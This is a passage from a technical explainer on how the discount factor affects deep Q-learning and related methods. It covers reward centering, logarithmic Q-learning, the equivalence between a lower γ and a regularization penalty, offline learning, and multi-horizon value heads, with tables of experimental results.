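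Centering worked less well on larger tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) first raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 without centering, using four algorithms on 15 simulated-robot tasks. The reward rate fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, by amounts ranging from tiny to more than half. On one swimming task, however, three of the four algorithms improved greatly. Centering made the declines smaller, but performance still fell at very high γ. Wan and colleagues also tested DQN on six Atari games modified to never end. There, centering changed the reward rate by between −2 and +26 per cent, with an average gain of 11 per cent.

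Centering doesn't carry over directly to ordinary games, because in tasks with episodes that end, subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Its average reward is −1, so centering makes every reward 0, and reaching the goal sooner no longer increases the agent's return.

### Compressing the values

*Observe and Look Further* deals with large values in games that end by compressing them. Its networks learn from the target

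h( r + γ · max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)) )

where h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z|+1) − 1) + 0.01z and h⁻¹ undoes h. The network's estimate for the next state is first converted back to points, then discounted and added to the reward, and the result is compressed again. A value of 1 becomes 0.42, a value of 100 becomes about 10, and a value of 10,000 becomes about 199. The agent performed significantly worse in tests on six games when it used the ordinary target instead, although training remained stable.

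If nothing in the game is random, the output converges to h(Q∗), the compressed form of the ordinary Q-value. Since h always increases, the greedy policy stays the same. With randomness, the error from averaging compressed outcomes can also change the ranking of actions. For example, an action might end the game with an even chance of 0 or 100 points. Its average compressed value is 5.0, which converts back to about 32 points. The greedy agent would therefore choose a certain 40 points over this gamble, which is worth 50 on average.

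The proof that learning converges in random environments also doesn't cover the agent's settings. It requires γ to be below 1 divided by the product of the steepest slopes of h and h⁻¹, which are 0.51 and 100, so the limit is about 0.02. The agent uses 0.999, so the only evidence that the method works at that γ is experimental.

### Raising the discount factor during training

If a high γ mainly causes trouble while the estimates are still poor, a designer can start with a low γ and raise it during training. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) did this with DQN in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After every 250,000 steps, they reduced 1 − γ by 2 per cent, which lengthens the horizon by about 2 per cent. Their γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95. They compared this schedule with a constant γ of 0.99, and in another test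 they also lowered the learning rate as γ rose.

| Game | Constant γ, 20M steps | Rising γ, 20M steps | Constant γ, 50M steps | Rising γ, 50M steps | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| *Q\*bert* | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| *Breakout* | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| *Enduro* | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
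| *Beam Rider* | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| *Space Invaders* | – | – | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

At 20 million steps, the rising γ gave higher average scores in four of five games. The *Seaquest* average is misleading because two of the five runs scored above 11,000 and the other three scored about 2,570, below every run with a constant γ. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low γ can reduce exploration and leave the agent stuck in a mediocre strategy, which may explain the three low scores.

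By 50 million steps, most of the advantage in *Q\*bert* had disappeared, so the schedule seems to have sped up learning more than it improved the final policy. The falling learning rate helped in every game, but the results don't include a falling learning rate with a constant γ, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on the schedule.

When François-Lavet and colleagues let γ keep rising past 0.99, scores in *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest* collapsed and the network severely overestimated its values. This suggests that starting with a low γ does not make a very high one safe later. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) used a more extreme schedule on a robot task. γ started at 0, so that wrong initial estimates could not enter the first targets, and reached its final value after 10,000 iterations.

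### When a very high discount factor works

Some networks train well without discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) used Double DQN to control a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits. At each step, the agent chooses how many candidate strings to try. Its reward is the number of bits gained minus the number of candidates evaluated. A good policy takes about 150 steps when n = 100, so a horizon of 100 steps does not cover the whole episode.

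They tested five values of γ, both with the plain rewards and with a negative constant added to every reward to encourage exploration. For n = 200, the best policies needed the following number of evaluations per bit:

| γ | Plain rewards | Shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 7.12 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 5.72 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 5.81 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.90 |

The best possible policy needs 5.61. With plain rewards, a higher γ led to steadily better policies, and γ = 1 came close to the optimum. With shifted rewards, γ = 0.99 was best, and that combination learned the fastest and most steadily. Nguyen and colleagues still describe undiscounted learning as fairly unstable.

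They suspect the shift does harm at high γ because adding a constant b to every reward moves the values by b/(1−γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. But these episodes end, so the true offset can't exceed b times the number of steps left, and the network's gradients leveled off instead of exploding. The agent may also have been learning a slightly different task, because the shift penalizes it for every step and a higher γ counts more of those penalties.

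Lengthening the horizon does not always make an agent respond to distant costs. *Planning or Learning* (2026) trained a DQN to schedule machine maintenance and found it largely insensitive to the cost of a breakdown. The paper suggests that breakdowns lay too far beyond the horizon to affect the Q-values, but raising γ to 0.999 left the agent's behaviour much the same.

### Why low discount factors fail

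Networks trained with a low γ usually do badly when rewards are rare, even though a low γ should make learning easier because errors shrink quickly and accumulate little. In some games with a time limit, the best policy for a low γ even scores higher than the best policy for a high γ. Van Seijen and colleagues designed an experiment to find out what causes the poor performance.

Microsoft Research's *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors by creating action gaps* uses a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end. The left exit gives +1 and the right exit gives −1. The agent can try to move left or right, and each move succeeds 75 per cent of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way. Always trying to go left is the best policy for every γ, so if an agent fails to learn it, the problem is in the learning, not the objective.

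Van Seijen and colleagues represented the learner's position with overlapping tiles, testing tile widths of 1, 2, 3 and 5 neighbouring states. A width of 1 gives an ordinary table. With wider tiles, updating one state also changes the values of its neighbours, as happens in a neural network. All four versions could represent the correct Q-values exactly. To remove exploration as a problem, they updated every state and action in each sweep. They counted a policy as a success only if it went left in all 50 states.

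The table worked for every γ. With wider tiles, final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold that rose with tile width.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested two explanations for why a low γ hurts performance, and their results supported neither. The usual explanation is that a low γ makes the action gap so small that small errors reverse the ranking of the best and second-best actions. They multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every action gap 100 times larger and should have improved performance, but it hardly changed. The other explanation is that the gap is too small compared with the values themselves. They added rewards that raised all values by 100, which should have hurt performance, but again there was no significant change.

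The second result seems to conflict with the evidence for reward centering, where large constants did slow learning. The results may differ because the chain experiment updated all states equally often, so their values could rise together without changing the differences between them.

Van Seijen and colleagues instead propose that the trouble arises because action gaps differ greatly in size between states. In the corridor, the gap is multiplied by γ for each extra cell between the agent and the reward. In a 50-cell corridor, the gap in the last cell is 1.6 times the gap in the second cell at γ = 0.99, 157 times at γ = 0.9, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ times at γ = 0.5. Multiplying the rewards by 100 or adding a constant to all values leaves these ratios unchanged, which would explain why neither change mattered.

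They measure the spread by taking the base-10 logarithm of the action gap in every state that has one and computing the standard deviation. In the chain, this standard deviation increases as γ falls. They suggest that a large spread hurts because minimising squared error tends to produce errors of similar size everywhere, so an error that is negligible near the reward can be much larger than the action gap far from it. They say this explanation needs further experiments.

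### Learning on a logarithmic scale

Testing the new explanation required a way to even out the action gaps without changing the best policy. Logarithmic Q-learning does this by storing the logarithm of each value:

f(x) = c · ln(x + γ^k) + d

In the corridor, a value of γ^j becomes roughly j · ln γ (with c = 1 and d = 0), so each step away from the reward lowers the stored value by the same amount and the action gaps become nearly equal. The constant γ^k avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It also sets the smallest value the learner can distinguish, about that of a reward of 1 that is k steps away. The settings c and d only scale and shift the stored numbers.

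If all rewards are positive or zero and nothing is random, the learner converts its estimate for the next state back to the ordinary scale, computes the usual target, takes the logarithm, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the result. When outcomes are random, averaging logarithms would give an underestimate, so the learner first moves its estimate a small distance towards the target on the ordinary scale, then takes the logarithm and moves the stored value towards that. The method converges fully only if the step on the ordinary scale shrinks to zero over time.

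A negative number has no logarithm, so the method keeps separate estimates for gains and losses. It trains one on the positive rewards and the other on the size of the negative rewards. To choose an action, the agent converts both back to the ordinary scale and subtracts the losses from the gains.

Van Seijen and colleagues proved that this difference converges to Q∗ when the estimates are stored in a table, even in random environments. So, unlike the compression in *Observe and Look Further*, the logarithm changes how the learner stores its estimates without changing what they measure once converted back. On the chain with wide tiles, the method found the best policy for every γ they tried, which strongly supports their explanation, at least for that task.

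They then built LogDQN, a DQN with separate outputs for gains and losses, and compared the two on 55 Atari games. To choose γ, they tried values from 0.84 to 0.99 on six games. DQN did best at 0.99 and LogDQN at 0.96. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.96 shortens the horizon from 100 decisions to 25, or 1.7 seconds of play. With these settings, LogDQN did better than DQN overall, though not in every game.

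This comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the chain experiment, because the two agents differ in more than γ. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS (2019) pointed out that LogDQN also has more output units. In their reply to the reviewers, Van Seijen and colleagues quoted another comment, that LogDQN was only marginally better than DQN on most games. They answered that the improvement was decent but that there was probably room for more.

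They also doubt that LogDQN did well only because a γ of 0.96 suits the games' true objective better. Much lower values, such as 0.1 and 0.5, gave no overall improvement on the six games. They think this may be because DQN's other settings suit a γ near 0.99.

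## Why can a lower discount factor than the task calls for give a better policy?

One reason to choose a lower γ is that training is slow and often unstable when γ is close to 1. Another is that the agent's information is limited, and a long horizon magnifies the errors in it. Even an agent that computes its policy exactly from that information may therefore do better with a training discount below the evaluation discount.

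### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

In *Tetris*, the natural γ is 1, since a cleared line counts the same whenever the player clears it. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), Petrik and Scherrer trained *Tetris* players with a method that repeats the Bellman update but can only approximate the values from a standard set of board features. They scored every player by the undiscounted number of lines cleared per game. Players trained with γ = 1 averaged about 4,000 lines, while those trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, a horizon of six to eight pieces, averaged a little over 20,000.

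Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, which comes from using the wrong γ, and an approximation error, which comes from computing the values badly. Lowering γ raises the bound on the discount error and reduces the bound on the approximation error, so the sum of the two bounds can be smallest at an intermediate γ. They also showed that the standard bound greatly overstates the approximation error near γ = 1, so the drop in that bound doesn't fully explain why a lower γ can give a better policy.

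Their other explanation is that rewards in *Tetris* are sparse. The board is 10 squares wide and a piece covers 4, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, but approximation errors enter at every step. A lower γ should therefore remove more error than reward. This is plausible, but their own calculation predicts a gain only when the approximation error is very large.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied errors that come from limited data. Their agent observes n random outcomes of every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and computes the best policy for the estimated model with a training discount γ. The loss is how much worse this policy is than the best one in the real environment, judged with the evaluation discount γe. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the agent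 knows them, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ R · (γe − γ) / ((1 − γe)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The part before the plus sign is the bias from the short horizon. It equals R times the difference between the two horizons, so it is 90R for γ = 0.9 and γe = 0.99. The rest is the estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

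The bias part of the bound is often much larger than the true bias. In the corridor, the greedy policy is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the true bias is zero. The estimation part is loose too. For a task with 10 states and 2 actions, at 95 per cent confidence and with N set to all 1,024 policies, the bound is smallest at a horizon of 10 steps only when there are about 11,000 samples of every action in every state. The bound is useful for its trend. With N fixed, the horizon that minimizes it grows with the square root of n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data.

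### Why fewer policies can be optimal at a low discount factor

An agent that picks the policy that performs best in an estimated model may pick one that looks good only by luck, and this is more likely when there are more candidate policies. Jiang and colleagues proved that γ controls the number of candidates. They fixed the rewards and counted every policy that is optimal for at least one possible set of transition probabilities.

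At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so errors in the transition probabilities can't affect the agent's choice of action. If each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal.

Raising γ never removes a policy from the count of those that are optimal in some environment. Suppose a policy is optimal in one environment at γ = 0.9. A slower version of that environment keeps the agent in its current state with probability 10/11 (about 0.909) on each step and otherwise moves it as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy's value in the slower version is exactly ten times its value in the original at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is still optimal.

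When γ is close enough to 1, at least A to the power S − 2 policies can be optimal, provided some state's best reward is lower than another's. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. The proof uses an environment where the chosen action in each state leads permanently to the state with the highest reward, and any other action leads permanently to a worse one. Over a long enough horizon, that difference outweighs any immediate reward, so almost any choice of actions can be optimal.

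This count works only if the agent knows the rewards. If the rewards could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ. For unknown rewards, Jiang and colleagues proved a similar bound using a measure of how well the possible value functions can fit random noise. They showed in experiments that this measure rises with γ, but did not prove it.

They also tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and γe = 0.99. The data consisted of 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. The best training discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65. In a related test, the policy's value in the estimated model kept rising with γ, while its value in the real environment rose and then fell. Supervised learning shows the same pattern when a model becomes complex enough to fit noise.

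The same trade-off appeared in a tree search that simulates possible futures from an exact model. Searching to an intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

A deep Q-network doesn't estimate transition probabilities, so these results don't apply to it directly. In a more directly relevant result, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ in the learning update is the same as keeping the higher γe and adding a penalty on large values.

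They start with a network that estimates the value V(s) of each state under a fixed policy. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the network's parameters change by

α · ( r + γV(s′) − V(s) ) · ∇V(s)

where α is the step size and ∇V(s), the gradient, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises V(s) fastest. The target r + γV(s′) counts as a fixed number. Multiplying the bracket by γe/γ and the step size by γ/γe leaves the change as it was:

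α(γ/γe) · ( (γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − (γe/γ)V(s) ) · ∇V(s)

Since (γe/γ)V(s) equals V(s) plus ((γe − γ)/γ)V(s), this is the same as

α(γ/γe) · [ ( (γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − V(s) ) · ∇V(s) − ((γe − γ)/γ) · V(s) · ∇V(s) ]

The part in round brackets is an ordinary update with discount γe and rewards multiplied by γe/γ. The part after it is the gradient of a penalty λV(s)², with

λ = (γe − γ)/(2γ)

because the gradient of V(s)² is 2V(s)∇V(s). (The penalty is added to half the squared error, so that the factors of 2 match.) If both procedures start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order, they have the same parameters after every step.

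Amit and colleagues prove the result for state values and for Q-values of a given policy, but the algebra also covers Q-learning, with Q(s, a; θ) in place of V(s) and max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) in place of V(s′). The derivation holds however the next state's value is computed, as long as γ multiplies it and the update treats it as fixed, and DQN's target meets both conditions. The penalty becomes λQ(s, a)². The result also holds on the last step of an episode, where the next value is 0.

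Consider a single state that loops back to itself and pays 1 on every step, with γ = 0.9 and γe = 0.99. The short-horizon learner settles where V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10. For the penalized learner, λ = 0.09/1.8 = 0.05 and the reward becomes 1.1. It stops changing when

1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0

which gives V = 1.1/0.11 = 10 again. Without the penalty or the reward scaling, the long-horizon value is 100.

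We can therefore read the same network's output of 10 as an exact value for γ = 0.9, a horizon of 10 steps, or as a heavily shrunken estimate for γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, in which case it is 90 too low. The network's parameters don't determine which reading is right.

The penalty shrinks distant rewards more than near ones. In this example, it divides the bootstrapped value by 1.1 at each step, so a reward 50 steps away is 117 times smaller than it would be at γ = 0.99, while an immediate reward keeps its full size. This uneven shrinkage can change the greedy policy, whereas shrinking every Q-value by the same factor would not.

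Multi-step targets make the penalty heavier. For targets that add up m rewards before bootstrapping, λ is (γe^m − γ^m)/(2γ^m). With the same two discount factors, λ is 0.80 with ten steps, compared with 0.05 with one step. Ten-step targets also match long-horizon learning less completely, because the rewards inside the ten steps still have the weights set by γ = 0.9.

### Tests on random grids and simulated robots

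Shrinking estimates is a standard way to limit the damage from noisy data. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when data is scarce, and compared it with L2 regularization, which penalizes the squares of the network's parameters. When the values are stored in a table and the data covers all states equally, lowering γ acts as a penalty of the same form as L2.

The experiment averaged results over 1,000 random 4×4 grids. In each grid, one square had an average reward of 1, the others had averages between −0.5 and 0.5, and the probability that a move succeeded varied from square to square. A learner estimated the values of a policy that moved at random, and its error was measured against the true values at γe = 0.99. With few recorded runs, learning with a γ below γe reduced the error significantly. L2 regularization did about as well.

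With a method that solves for the values directly instead of step by step, both kinds of regularization helped at every data size. The step-by-step learner may have benefited less from regularization because its estimates started at zero and it stopped early, so they were already shrunken. Its 5,000 updates, with shrinking step sizes, amount to roughly 56 full updates per state. After that many updates at γ = 0.99, an error shared by all states would still be 57 per cent of its starting size.

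Two other properties of the data mattered:

- **Coverage:** In data sets of 400 transitions, a lower γ helped more when the data covered the states evenly.
- **Mixing:** A process mixes slowly if it takes a long time to forget where it started. With two runs of 50 steps, a lower γ helped more when mixing was slow, probably because such runs represent the whole grid poorly.

Both affected L2 regularization in the same way. When the learner also improved its policy over five rounds of collecting data, the two methods again gave similar gains, and combining them could work considerably better than using either alone.

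Amit and colleagues ran their larger tests on the MuJoCo robots using TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains its Q-values by bootstrapping. They allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience, trained with 20 random seeds per setting, and measured the undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. The best γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer steps, such as 0.8 on the four-legged Ant. L2 regularization, tested at γ = 0.999, gave smaller gains on some tasks and larger ones on others, especially with the least data.

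These tests are the most relevant to a designer who wants the highest score, but they don't isolate overfitting. TD3 made one update per step of experience, so a run with less data also had less training. A low γ could have performed better partly because its values converge faster.

### Equal shrinkage for unequal data

Lowering γ doesn't account for how much data the learner has on each state and action, though ideally a learner would rely on its data where it has plenty and shrink its estimates where it has little. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024) that planning with a lower γ gives the same policy as planning with γe in a changed environment. At each step in that environment, the agent has a probability of (γe − γ)/γe of jumping to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of its current state and action. For γ = 0.9 and γe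 = 0.99, that probability is 1 in 11.

The expected value after a jump is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect the best policy in a task that never ends. Removing that constant leaves the original environment with the next state's value multiplied by γe · 10/11 = 0.9.

For an agent that estimates transition probabilities, lowering the discount factor amounts to adding imaginary observations to the data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one imaginary transition for every ten real ones. An action tried 10 times gets 1, and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100, even though its estimates are already more reliable. An ordinary statistical prior would add the same number to both, so its influence would fade as data accumulated.

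Rathnam and colleagues compared such a prior with a lower γ on three small tasks, using 5,000 data sets. The prior gave clearly better policies on two tasks and similar ones on the third, a version of Amit and colleagues' grid. Setting the amount of regularization separately for each state and action came close to or beat the best single setting, without any tuning. This method also worked well on a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours.

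The version for learners that estimate Q-values directly did worse than even a single fixed setting. It minimized the error of each Q-value separately, but a good policy depends on getting the differences between Q-values right. So this remedy is not yet available for a deep Q-network.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Limited data makes a long horizon unreliable, and limited observation can make it less useful. Every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ above which the optimal policy stops changing. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) bounds the loss from planning with γ below this threshold. The bound depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state and how much the value differs between states. If actions have no effect on what comes next, γ = 0 is enough to find an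 optimal policy.

Hiding part of the state tends to reduce both, though the value differences can grow when γ is high. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random tasks with 10 states each, then merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups whose members the agent could not tell apart. The threshold tended to fall as they merged more states, and with a single group, γ = 0 was optimal. They computed the optimal policies exactly, so this benefit doesn't depend on noisy estimates.

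They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to the readings of position, speed and angle. They used PPO, which learns a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. At each noise level, they trained 10 agents for each of five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. Without noise, 0.98 was best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

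An earlier paper, *Improving Offline Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs by Reducing Discount Factors* (2018), found a similar gain in planning. When the state is hidden, a planner can work with the agent's beliefs about it, or save memory and computation by working with the states themselves. For planners that work with states, lowering γ significantly improved results on the original problem.

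### Learning from a fixed recording

In offline learning, the agent trains only on recorded behaviour, so if it overestimates an action that is rare in the recording, it can't try that action and discover the mistake. Offline methods therefore usually add some pessimism about unfamiliar actions. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound for such methods with the same two parts as Jiang and colleagues' bound. The estimation error in this bound also grows when the recording poorly covers the situations that the best policy would encounter, so poor coverage favours a lower γ.

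They tested this on simulated robots with 50 recordings of moderately skilled behaviour, to which they added up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. One of the methods was TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions. Its scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, were:

| Robot | No random fragments, γ = 0.99 | No random fragments, γ = 0.95 | 100 random fragments, γ = 0.99 | 100 random fragments, γ = 0.95 |
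|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 62.0 | 52.2 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

On the clean recordings, the lower γ reduced Walker2d's score by about 10 points. With the random fragments added, Walker2d walked with the lower γ but failed almost completely with the higher one. Neither change affected HalfCheetah much. Each score averages only three runs, but the differences for Walker2d and Hopper are far larger than the spread between runs. In a separate test, the best γ rose with the number of skilled recordings.

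Hu and colleagues also argue that a low γ is itself a form of pessimism. They prove that lowering γ gives the policy an agent would choose if it expected an occasional jump to the worst possible state. But by Rathnam and colleagues' theorem, the destination doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every state and action. An agent that expected a jump to the best possible state would choose the same policy, so pessimism is only one way to describe what a low γ does.

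Hu and colleagues tested this idea with SAC-N, an algorithm that trains several Q-networks at once, on tasks for a simulated hand. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score for twirling a pen from 3.6 to 97.1, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the score for opening a door from 2.2 to 106.4. On a task that involved moving a ball, the score stayed below 1 with both the higher and the lower γ. They present these as results without other pessimism, but the agent used 50 Q-networks, and they list such ensembles among the existing conservative methods. They also found that a low γ alone did worse than the best offline methods, probably because the same γ applies to every state and action.

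A long horizon can do harm in another way when an agent learns to reach goals. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained agents on recordings, using states the robot reached later as goals. Here γ set how far ahead the goals tended to be, so it did not act through the Bellman update. In the tests, a perfect planner always gave the agent nearby goals, which kept the difficulty the same.

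Agents that imitated the recorded actions became much worse at reaching even these nearby goals after training on distant ones, while agents that also learned values declined less. Zhou and colleagues explain that a distant goal gives little information about which action to take now, because many routes lead to it. The agents learned to pay less attention to the goal and more to the current state. Extra data of the same kind would not make those distant goals more informative.

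## What do networks with several or adjustable discount factors estimate?

Any single fixed γ is a compromise, so some networks estimate Q-values for several discount factors at once, and others adjust γ as they learn. Their outputs do not always estimate the discounted return for a single γ.

### A value head for each discount factor

Fedus and colleagues trained networks with ten value heads, each with its own discount factor. The body of the network turns the screen images into a list of features h(s), and head i computes its Q-values from that list:

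Qᵢ(s, a) = f(Wᵢ h(s) + bᵢ)

Each head i has its own weights Wᵢ and bᵢ, and f is a fixed function. A head is a single layer on top of the shared body, so ten heads need little more computation than one. Every head learns from the same experience, but the target for head i multiplies head i's own estimate of the next state's value by γᵢ.

The largest γ in the Atari experiments was 0.99, so the extra heads add shorter horizons, and the network's longest horizon is no longer than DQN's. The agent can act on any one head or on a weighted sum of them, and with suitable weights the sum approximates Q-values under other discount curves, such as a hyperbolic one.

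### Reading the timing of rewards

Q-values at several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay, which a single Q-value mixes up. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy after the action, and let m_t be the expected reward t steps after the first. The Q-value at discount factor γ is

Q(γ) = m₀ + m₁γ + m₂γ² + m₃γ³ + …

For a single γ, the Q-value is one number. Over a range of γ it is a curve, and the expected rewards m₀, m₁, m₂, … are the coefficients of its power series. The curve is the generating function of this sequence of rewards. Two different sequences can't have the same curve, so the curve determines the expected reward at every step. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, use the same fact but call the function by its engineering name, the z-transform.

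If rewards can come only on the first three steps, three heads are enough. Take γ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and a policy that earns 3 points on the second step and 5 on the third. The Q-values are 0, 2.75 and 8. From these three values, we can solve for the expected rewards:

m₀ = Q(0)

m₁ = 4Q(0.5) − 3Q(0) − Q(1)

m₂ = 2Q(0) + 2Q(1) − 4Q(0.5)

This gives 0, 3 and 5, as it should. These are still averages, so they don't separate certain rewards from uncertain ones.

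The formulas also show why the method is sensitive to error. They multiply Q(0.5) by 4, so an error of 0.1 in that head shifts m₁ and m₂ by 0.4 in opposite directions. Longer delays are much worse. Compare one reward of 2 points after 50 steps with two rewards of 1 point each, after 45 and 55 steps:

| γ | Q-value of 2 points after 50 steps | Q-value of 1 point after 45 steps and 1 after 55 |
|---|---|---|
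| 0.9 | 0.0103 | 0.0118 |
| 0.96 | 0.2598 | 0.2652 |
| 0.99 | 1.2100 | 1.2115 |
| 0.999 | 1.9024 | 1.9024 |

The difference stays below 0.0055 for every γ between 0 and 1. The two cases can't be distinguished from a network's estimates unless the errors are smaller than that, and the errors of trained Q-networks are often far larger. Ten heads also give only ten equations, too few to determine the rewards on a hundred separate steps. Masset and colleagues use a regularized decoder, which discourages extreme solutions but makes the timing less precise. The fixed-horizon value functions of De Asis, Chan and colleagues avoid the problem, but they need a value function for every step.

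Rough timing is easier to recover when there is only one reward. If the reward comes after t steps, the ratio of its discounted values at two discount factors is (γ₁/γ₂)^t, whatever the reward's size. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.99, a ratio of 0.386 means a delay of 10 steps, and a 10 per cent error in the ratio changes the estimated delay by about one step.

Masset and colleagues tested this on a track of 15 states with one reward, whose size and position changed between episodes. They used a table to learn the starting state's value for γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, then trained a small network to estimate the time of the reward from those three values. This network was more accurate than one that received values for only one γ.

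Using several discount factors also made it possible to estimate the reward's timing before the values had converged. With one γ, a low value can mean that the reward is late or that the value has had too few updates. But if the values for different γs all start at zero and learn at the same rate, too few updates shrink them by the same factor. Their ratios, which indicate the reward's timing, stay the same.

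### Heads that describe different behaviour

All of this requires every head to evaluate the same policy. But if each head's Q-learning target uses the maximum over that head's own Q-values, each head estimates the values of the policy that is greedy for its own γ, and these policies can differ between heads.

Suppose the agent can either take 1 point on the first step or wait for 3 points on the third. The optimal value is the larger of 1 and 3γ², so the heads at γ = 0, 0.5 and 1 converge to 1, 1 and 3. The formulas for the three-step example give expected rewards of 1, −2 and 4, but no policy in this task incurs a penalty or earns 4 points. The recovered sequence is meaningless because the values at 0 and 0.5 come from taking the 1 point, while the value at 1 comes from waiting.

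When the agent acts on the head for γ = 0.99, the head for γ = 0.9 estimates the discounted return the agent would get if it switched to acting on that head, not the return it actually gets at γ = 0.9. Fedus and colleagues derive their formulas for a fixed policy but propose training the heads with standard Q-learning, so the formulas may not hold exactly for the learned values. A designer can use the same next action in every head's target so that all the heads evaluate the same policy and their differences reflect the timing of rewards.

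### Several time scales in the brain

Neuroscientists have found a similar spread of discount factors in animals. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to signal errors in reward prediction, much like the error that drives Q-learning. Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with water delivered after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and recorded 50 dopamine neurons. The neurons responded less to odours that predicted longer delays, and the rate of this decline varied between neurons.

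The researchers could use the combined responses to decode when the water was due, and did so better than with a model that gave every neuron the same discount factor. The neurons' discount factors in this task correlated with those in another task, so the discount factor seems to be a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that time horizons in rats differ between parts of the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals.

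Sousa and colleagues, also in *Nature* in 2025, found that dopamine neurons jointly map when a reward might arrive and how big it might be, according to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025). This map contains more information than values at many discount factors, because those values give only the average reward for each step. Sousa (2024) had described a learning method that estimates the joint distribution of reward times and sizes.

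### Learning the differences between horizons

Values for different discount factors overlap heavily, since all of them count near rewards almost in full. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) introduces TD(Δ), which learns the differences between them. For a fixed policy and discount factors γ₀ < γ₁ < … < γ_Z, it learns the ordinary value V₀ for the shortest horizon, and for each longer horizon the difference

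W_z(s) = V_z(s) − V_{z−1}(s)

Adding V₀ and all the differences gives V_Z, the ordinary value for the longest horizon. Subtracting the Bellman equation for V_{z−1} from the one for V_z gives an equation for the difference:

W_z(s) = E[ (γ_z − γ_{z−1}) · V_{z−1}(s′) + γ_z · W_z(s′) ]

The reward r cancels, and a small multiple of the shorter-horizon value takes its place. Each difference is therefore a value function whose rewards come from the value at the next shorter horizon. The subtraction works only if both Bellman equations use the same next action, so this method also fails if each equation takes its own maximum.

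TD(Δ) doubles the horizon from each discount factor to the next. In the difference between the values for horizons of 100 and 50 steps, a reward after t steps has weight 0.99^t − 0.98^t. This weight is 0 for an immediate reward, 0.09 after 10 steps, 0.25 at its peak after about 69 steps, and 0.05 after 300. The difference therefore mainly measures rewards at middle distances.

Splitting the value doesn't speed up learning by itself. In a table with one learning rate for all components, the components' errors add up to the ordinary error for γ_Z, so the sum of the components changes exactly as an ordinary estimate would. The split can help only if the components have different settings, such as different learning rates or different numbers of rewards in their targets.

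*Composite Q-learning* (2019) extends TD(Δ) to an agent with Q-values and a separate policy network. The policy network supplies the next action for every component. This extension uses only one-step targets.

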